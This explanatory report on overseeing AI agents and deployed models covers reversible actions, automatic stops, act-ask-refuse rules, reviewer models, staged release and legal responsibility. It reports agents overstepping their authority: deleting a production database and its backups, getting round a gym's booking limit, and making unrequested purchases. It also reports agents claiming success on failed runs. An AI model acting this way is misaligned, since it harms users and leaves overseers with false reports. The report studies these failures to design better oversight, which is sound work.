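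### Actions that someone can undo

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as writing a draft instead of sending a message or moving a file to a recycle bin instead of erasing it. An agent can also do a dry run, which shows what a command would change without changing it.

Being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the university lab took several days to notice the damage to its agent's registry.

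Backups also need to be kept where the agent's credentials can't change them. Such backups protect the data, but customers still have to wait for someone to restore it. Railway says it recovered PocketOS's data from separate copies, but OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

Some actions can't be undone. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that got around a gym's limit on advance bookings and removed another customer from a waiting list, then couldn't reverse the removal. Restoring the list from a backup wouldn't give that customer back a class they had missed. A backup also can't recall a disclosed medical record or a drug that a patient has already received. The agent has to ask a person before taking such actions because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting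 Systems* (2026) points out, asking afterwards only notifies them.

### Stopping and falling back

An automatic stop pauses a system when a measurement crosses a limit, such as the number of failed attempts or the share of missing inputs. The measurement should come from outside the agent. In an experiment with agents that operate a computer, *CURA* (2026) found that 90% of failed runs ended with a claim of success, and that no agent reported its own failure. *CURA* therefore leaves the agent unchanged and adds a separate alarm that uses screenshots and records of the agent's actions.

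The stop should also work without the agent's cooperation. Yue's typed orders had no effect, but revoking the agent's access to the mailbox would have prevented further deletions. Automatic stops are best at catching failures that repeat or build up. A single plausible mistake may never cross a limit, and a nine-second deletion may finish before the stop triggers.

Stopping a model leaves its work undone, so the organisation needs a fallback. A hospital could switch off a sepsis score when recent vital signs are missing, and rely on nurses' regular checks or a simple rule instead. A rule that depends on the same missing readings will fail at the same time. Staff can see how simple rules work and where they are likely to fail, though such rules aren't necessarily more accurate than learned models.

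If people are to take over when a system fails, there must be enough of them (42 in the earlier example of 10,000 daily decisions), with enough recent practice. Returning to older software can make the failure worse, as it did at Knight, where it spread the fault to more servers. Staff should therefore disconnect a faulty system before trying to repair it.

### When to act, ask or refuse

An agent that asks about everything wears people out, and one that never asks will eventually do something expensive. The choice can be treated as a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, L the cost if it is, and k the cost of asking, including the person's time and the delay. The agent should ask when

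p × L > k

Suppose that asking costs $2 and each of these actions has a 1% chance of being wrong:

| Action | Cost if wrong | Expected loss | Ask? | Ask whenever p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive an email | $1 | $0.01 | No | Never |
| Order a returnable item | $20 | $0.20 | No | 10% |
| Delete a folder with no backup | $5,000 | $50 | Yes | 0.04% |

If a backup cut the cost of a wrong deletion to $20, the model would not need to ask a person before deleting. Making actions reversible therefore reduces interruptions as well as damage.

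The rule assumes that the person always catches the error. If they catch it only half the time, asking about the deletion reduces the expected loss from $50 to $25. If deleting the folder would save the user only $10, the agent should refuse, because the expected loss exceeds the benefit whether or not it asks. It should also refuse anything the user has no right to authorise, regardless of the calculation.

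The probability of error, p, is the hardest number to obtain, and models often underestimate it on unfamiliar cases. If the agent estimates 0.01% when the true figure is 1%, it will delete the folder without asking. Actions that could do the most harm should therefore require approval however confident the agent is. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary.

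Some companies already combine fixed rules with judgement. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block the most dangerous commands and let an automated reviewer judge the rest. An engineer at Gusto weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be, and checks each step by hand when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic published these accounts to promote its own product, so they illustrate the practice but are weak evidence of how well it works.

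### Safety Sentry

*Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, July 2026) presents a small model that reviews each action an agent proposes and chooses "execute", "ask" or "refuse". The researchers collected 9,203 examples from office software and existing safety tests. Two language models labelled each example, and the researchers settled the models' disagreements and checked the whole test set.

Safety Sentry gives each choice a probability: p_E for execute, p_A for ask and p_R for refuse. If refusing is the most probable choice, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

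q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and executes the action if q is at least a threshold τ. An operator can raise τ to get more questions without retraining the model. The main test used 0.68. If q were the true probability that acting without approval is right, the cost rule would set τ at 1 − k/L, so 0.68 would suit an action where asking costs about a third as much as the error. Deleting the $5,000 folder would need a τ of 0.9996. The threshold that best balanced needless questions against unapproved actions was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

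Chen, Hu and Wang kept one service, email, out of the training data. The table compares Safety Sentry with Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for this task.

| | Familiar services | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry: correct choice | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Asked when it should have acted | 5.1% | 16.5% |
| Acted when it should have asked | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7: correct choice | 72.7% | 80.8% |

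Most of the increase in Safety Sentry's errors came from needless questions, which are safer than unapproved actions but add to people's fatigue. It still refused about 93% of the actions it should have refused. But the drop of under six points probably understates the effect of the new service. Claude Opus 4.7 did better on email than on the other services, which suggests that the email cases were easier, and Safety Sentry's lead shrank from 18 points to less than 5. Much of its gain from training seems specific to the familiar services.

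Automated reviewers in general have this weakness because they are models too. A reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots if developers trained both on similar data. It can block some bad actions, but fixed permissions should still limit what the agent can do when the reviewer is wrong.

### Agents that ask

Zhang and colleagues found that agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the simulated user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the runs in which they did not. Agents consulted the user in 31.8% of runs overall. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). Runs with a question still had less overstepping after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.75).

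This doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach, because the agents chose when to ask. Suppose half the tasks have an obvious boundary, and agents notice the problem and ask in 50% of them and overstep in 10%. In the other half the boundary is hidden, and agents ask in 14% and overstep in 28%. Even if asking had no effect, agents would overstep in about 14% of the runs with a question and 21% of those without one, which is almost exactly the observed pattern. The adjustment for subject area wouldn't remove this difference between tasks.

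The count also includes any question asked before the task was finished, even if the agent had already overstepped. The simulated user always answered and refused improper proposals, while the real people in Yan's experiment approved many of them. A better test would give agents the same tasks but randomly require them to ask in some runs and prevent them from asking in others. Asking probably helps when the user gives a good answer, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

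### Approving a plan

A user can approve an agent's plan at the start instead of answering questions along the way. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four oversight strategies with 48 people on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success in stopping such actions to the same extent once they became visible.

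A plan therefore seems better at preventing trouble than at helping people respond to it. The study also suggests that people step in when they can recognise that a risky moment needs their judgement, so more controls alone may not be enough. With 48 participants spread over four strategies, the study can't show which strategy is best, and none rated highest on every measure of users' opinions.

A plan also leaves out details, so someone who approves "remove the old test data" can't see that the agent will later enter the wrong volume's identifier. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a system whose users approved 82% of the coding plans it produced, and notes that approval doesn't show how carefully anyone read them. Some people also assumed that the agent had followed the plan, so they checked the code less.

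### Releasing a system in stages

All of these safeguards depend on guesses about how a system will fail. A staged release tests those guesses while the possible harm is still small.

The first stage is silent running, in which the model handles real cases but nobody acts on its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model this way that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random held-out fifth of the original data but 0.50, no better than guessing, in the silent trial, where it labelled every kidney as obstructed.

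The new patients were younger and differed in which side was affected, so the team first adjusted for age and side, but this raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, which was JPEG for the original images and PNG for the new ones. Converting the new images brought the AUROC to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. Doctors had not seen the predictions, so the fault didn't affect anyone's care.

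*From prediction to practice* reports a smaller drop, from an AUROC of 0.65 in validation to 0.61 over 13 months of silent running, for a model that predicts missed MRI appointments. Before a silent run starts, the organisation should decide what result is good enough, including the error rate at the threshold it will use and the results for important groups of patients. It also needs enough cases to show that serious errors are rare. If a system makes none in n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no serious errors.

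Silent running can't show how predictions will change treatment. It is also harder with agents, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. An organisation can run the agent on a copy of its systems, or record the next action it proposes while a person does the work.

In the second stage, the system acts on a small, randomly chosen share of cases, while existing practice continues for the rest. If there are 10,000 decisions a day and the system makes 5% of them, an unexpected error rate of 4% causes 20 errors a day, instead of the 400 if it made them all. Staff can check all 500 of the system's decisions, and because the cases are chosen at random, they can fairly compare outcomes between the two groups.

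Suppose the organisation expects a 1% error rate and decides to return the system to silent running if it finds 20 or more errors in the first 1,000 decisions. If the true rate is 1%, this happens by chance about 0.3% of the time. If the true rate is 4%, the system will almost certainly be sent back, but at 2% the odds are roughly even, so reliably detecting a smaller rise takes more than 1,000 decisions. A single very serious error should also send the system back. To advance, the system should stay under the error limit and do at least as well as existing practice on the outcomes that matter.

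In the third stage, use expands in steps while staff still check a random sample. Rare failures may appear only now, and the data can change after earlier tests have gone well. The system should go back to an earlier stage when it moves to a new hospital or record system, or when the model is updated, because the earlier evidence came from different conditions. The same applies when an agent gets a new tool or wider permissions.

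*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* finds that thresholds for action and plans for correcting a model after release remain poorly specified in health care. It cites a review in which 84% of the frameworks for introducing AI covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. A hospital using a framework that omits improvement may prepare its release carefully and still have no agreed error rate at which to switch the model off.

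## Who is responsible for an unsupervised system

Agreeing on an error rate at which to switch off a model does little good unless someone is responsible for checking the rate and acting on it. Suppose a company fits a sepsis model to data from adults on general wards and sells it to a hospital. Two years later the hospital opens a cancer unit, and the record system scores the patients there too because nobody excluded them. Their scores are too low, and one patient gets antibiotics too late and dies. Nobody had caught the error because the IT department checked only that the software was running, the ward staff assumed that IT also checked its accuracy, and the company received no data from the new unit.

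The company, the hospital and the doctor can each offer a defense, and all three may be true. The company can point to its instructions, which never covered such patients. The hospital can say that it bought a tested product and left treatment to its doctors, and the doctor can say that the hospital supplied the score without any warning.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by learning machines whose makers could neither predict nor control what they would do, so that blaming anyone seems unfair. The hospital's problem, by contrast, was foreseeable, and either the company or the hospital could have prevented it cheaply, but neither had given anyone the task. A rule can close this kind of gap by assigning the task in advance.

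AI agents usually involve more parties. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, people could have blamed Anthropic for the model, Cursor for the coding product, Railway for the hosting, or PocketOS's founder for creating the token.

### The moral crumple zone

People sometimes blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the system's human supervisor to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The supervisor takes the moral and legal blame despite having had little control, which protects the system and the people who designed it.

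One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also put up with a recurring clog for weeks rather than shut down the reactor. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error.

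In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also faulted Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly. Her job was to watch a car that nearly always drove itself correctly, which is the kind of job Bainbridge warned about in 1983.

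*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The three companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief said the investigation had failed, not the technology, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but they had not chosen to use such an unreliable system.

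It is therefore worth asking what a supervisor could see, how much time they had and whether they could have stopped the system. In the hospital example, the doctor could have examined the patient but had no way of knowing that scores were too low across the whole unit.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The duties described here apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets welfare benefits, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. A coding agent that deletes a database would usually not count as high-risk, because the classification depends mainly on a system's purpose rather than on how much damage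 it could do.

Article 14 mostly binds providers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, a check that might have prevented the Detroit arrest. But EU or national law can exempt the police from this check on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

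Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and make sure any input data they control is relevant and representative. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the regulator. These duties would have required the hospital in the example to put someone in charge of the score and to check whether the instructions covered the cancer patients.

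The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions, but the article doesn't set a minimum or specify whose data the figure must come from. An AUROC of 0.83 from the developer's own hospitals could therefore be reported correctly and still mislead a buyer elsewhere. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret robustness in the article as resilience against disruptions to performance. That would plausibly include distribution shift, but it doesn't settle how large a drop in accuracy would break the law.

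The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Deployers hold much of that data. A provider that never learns which patients developed sepsis can't calculate the model's sensitivity.

An organisation can become a provider without meaning to. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that a company building an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, can take on the provider's duties even if another company made the underlying model. Under the draft, having a person in the loop has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

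### Postponed dates and old systems

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 14, 15 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2027 as the previous date for the second group. Legislators delayed the articles because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

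The Omnibus postponed only parts of the Act's third chapter, and Article 72, which requires providers to monitor their systems, is in the ninth. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore treats the monitoring duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for systems in many regulated products. But the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor compliance with don't apply to these systems until 2028, and neither does the article that defines which of them are high-risk. The Commission's template for monitoring plans is due only in September 2027. It is hard to see what a regulator could enforce in the meantime.

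A more lasting weakness is the treatment of systems already in use. If a high-risk system is on the market before the new dates, the Act's rules for such systems will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption for older systems fits predictive models badly because, unlike a machine that stays safe as long as nobody alters it, they can get worse without being changed. This happened to the four hospital models that Kopanitsa followed. A private company could keep such a model running for years outside these rules, and would have a reason to avoid the redesign that might fix it.

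### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018, regardless of the AI Act's dates. Article 22 bars organisations that decide how to use people's personal data from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects based solely on automated processing. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

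A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". Green notes that under regulators' guidance, a decision may still count as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. This discourages rubber-stamping, but the rate of disagreement is a poor measure of how well people review decisions. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who overrules 500 decisions to show independence must overrule at least 400 correct ones.

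SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated credit scores and left the lending decisions to banks. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. An agency in that position can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just because a bank employee signs the loan refusal.

### Bank models and medical devices in the United States

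On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that had guided American banks on managing models. The replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), recommends that banks name the people responsible for each stage of a model's life, compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. It also recommends that the model be challenged by experts with enough independence and influence to force changes. Banks should consider further analysis before using a model beyond its original purpose, according to the guidance, and should also monitor models they buy from others. This advice, if followed, would have prevented most of what went wrong in the hospital example.

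The guidance announced in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is unenforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The bulletin went to every national bank, but regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The regulators also exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling it novel and rapidly evolving, and tell banks to work out suitable controls themselves. They exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them too. Robodebt's averaging would probably have counted as simple arithmetic. The best-developed guidance on supervising models would therefore not cover many of the systems that caused the most trouble when unsupervised.

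A medical device manufacturer generally has to get the FDA's permission again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which discourages updates to a model that is losing accuracy. Since December 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application.

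A plan for a sepsis model might allow the manufacturer to refit the model every year if the new version's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay within agreed limits on recent patients. Changes outside the plan still need review. These plans make a model easier to repair, but they are voluntary, and they don't make anyone at the hospital responsible for noticing that it needs repair.

### Liability when an automated system causes harm

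Courts can assign responsibility after a system fails, even where no regulator had already done so. In the best-known case, a small one, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot in November 2022 about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, and the airline refused.

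In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt. A tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

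The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was easy to decide because one company ran the chatbot, set the policy and kept the money. It shows that a deployer can't pass responsibility to its software, but it doesn't help much with disputes between a deployer and the software's developer.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is aimed at manufacturers. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the injured person shows that it is likely.

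Under the old rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The revised directive removes this defence where the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and the manufacturer still controlled that part of the product. This could matter a lot for models whose performance declines over time. But no court has decided whether a model is defective when it works exactly as it did on the day of sale and only the patients have changed.

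The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, and only individuals can claim. PocketOS could not claim under it, because it is a company and lost business data. Someone who received a false debt notice could not claim either, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. The Commission also proposed another directive to make it easier to sue those who use AI carelessly, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against a careless deployer therefore depend mostly on national law.

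### Does agency law fit AI agents?

Agency law already governs people who act on someone else's behalf. The person who delegates is the principal, and the person who acts is the agent. A principal is bound by what an agent does with actual authority, which is permission the agent reasonably believes it has. The principal can also be bound by apparent authority, when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission.

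The distinction between actual and apparent authority fits the problem of authorised scope quite well. When OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for a journalist who had asked only for prices, it had no actual authority to buy them. But the order came from the journalist's account with a valid card, and a shop can't be expected to check whether the customer approved every such order. Apparent authority would be a natural reason to let the shop keep the money.

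The analogy with a human agent fails when the agent exceeds its authority. A human may have to compensate the principal, which gives them a reason to be careful, but an AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly. American law on electronic transactions similarly allows software to form a contract that no human has reviewed.

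Treating the agent as a tool lets outsiders claim against the user, but this may be hard on users. A person who typed one sentence would bear the loss from an action that only the developer could have made less likely. The user could try to recover the loss from the developer, but their contract may limit what the developer owes. Making the agent a legal person would not help unless someone also gave it assets or insurance, and the agent could become another crumple zone, absorbing blame that belongs to a company.

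### Government guidance on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and permissions before deployment, divide responsibilities clearly among everyone involved, choose the points at which a person must approve an action, and give users enough information and training to use agents responsibly. Assigning responsibility before an agent starts work directly addresses the gap in accountability, but the framework is voluntary and carries no penalty for organisations that ignore it.

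*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, concentrates on agents from different organisations that deal with each other. It distinguishes three settings. An organisation that controls all the agents can change or stop them itself. When several organisations share a platform with agreed rules, each depends on the other members. When agents meet on the open internet with no common authority, some failures can't be fixed by any single organisation.

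Reid and colleagues identify who is in a position to act on each risk and mark the risks that fall to no existing actor. Their report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't decide who should take on those risks. For example, when an AI agent makes unwanted contributions to a volunteer's software project, the volunteer can reject them one at a time but has no control over the agent and may not be able to find out who runs it.

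### Should the law require human oversight?

Much of this law relies on a human supervisor. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it called human oversight and other safeguards "strictly necessary" to protect safety and fundamental rights. One argument for requiring oversight by law is that rules can't anticipate every case, so fair treatment needs someone who can consider a person's circumstances. Another is that an organisation under pressure to save money may remove its reviewers, as Australia did with the compliance officers who checked debts before Robodebt.

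Green disagrees with relying on human oversight. He collected 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on the oversight of government algorithms. They restricted solely automated decisions, insisted on human discretion or required "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that most of the evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect of them. Explaining the algorithm's output is a popular remedy, but it can make people trust wrong advice more.

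The more serious criticism is that a weak safeguard can be worse than none, because a court or an agency that believes a person will catch the errors may approve an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected. Green's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending. The court worried about errors and bias, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It also upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, since the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

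He would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision, and that experiments support any human oversight it plans. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. His starting point depends on how far the algorithm has earned trust and how much the decision needs individual judgement:

| | Little need for judgement | Great need for judgement |
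|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People alone decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Green would let a well-tested algorithm make routine decisions with little or no human review. Some human oversight laws would require a reviewer for those decisions, who might make the results worse.

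The experiments on reviewers support his demand for proof, because catch rates varied too widely for anyone to assume a particular reviewer will be effective. That variation also counts against his view that agencies should presume oversight ineffective in every setting, because the intensive-care doctors stopped most of the unsafe doses under conditions an organisation can copy.

The dispute is partly about what oversight means. Green uses the word for a person's judgement when an algorithm makes a particular decision. The AI Act also requires people to monitor the system over time and to be able to stop it. A tired reviewer's approval of bad commands is weak evidence about whether an analyst with a monthly table of outcomes would notice that sensitivity had halved. In the hospital example, checking each score would probably have failed, but a person assigned to compare scores with outcomes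 in each unit might well have found the problem.

The final Act answers some of Green's objections. A human in the loop doesn't exempt a system from the accuracy requirements, and overseers must have real authority. But the Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but doesn't define a test for this. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks for AI agents list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether they realistically can. They argue that in practice nearly all the work of oversight falls on users, who have few tools for it. A provider could satisfy the wording of Article 14 with a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and leave the user to take the blame.

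The best rule would probably combine the two positions. The law should require every consequential system to have a named person with the power to stop it, because otherwise nobody may notice that it is failing. It should let an organisation count case-by-case review as a safeguard only after a test has shown which planted errors the reviewers catch under realistic working conditions.

Such a rule would have drawbacks. Green suggests starting with laboratory studies of ordinary people and then testing the professionals who will use the system. A national agency can afford these studies more easily than a small clinic can. The results would also go out of date quickly for agents, whose models may change every few months. And public approval, which suits a city's police department, has no obvious equivalent for a private company that uses a coding agent.

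An organisation whose reviewers fail the test could leave the decision to people, improve the conditions of review, or show that the system is safe enough without reviewers because its permissions are narrow and its actions reversible. It could no longer deploy the system unchanged and hold the reviewers responsible for errors they missed.
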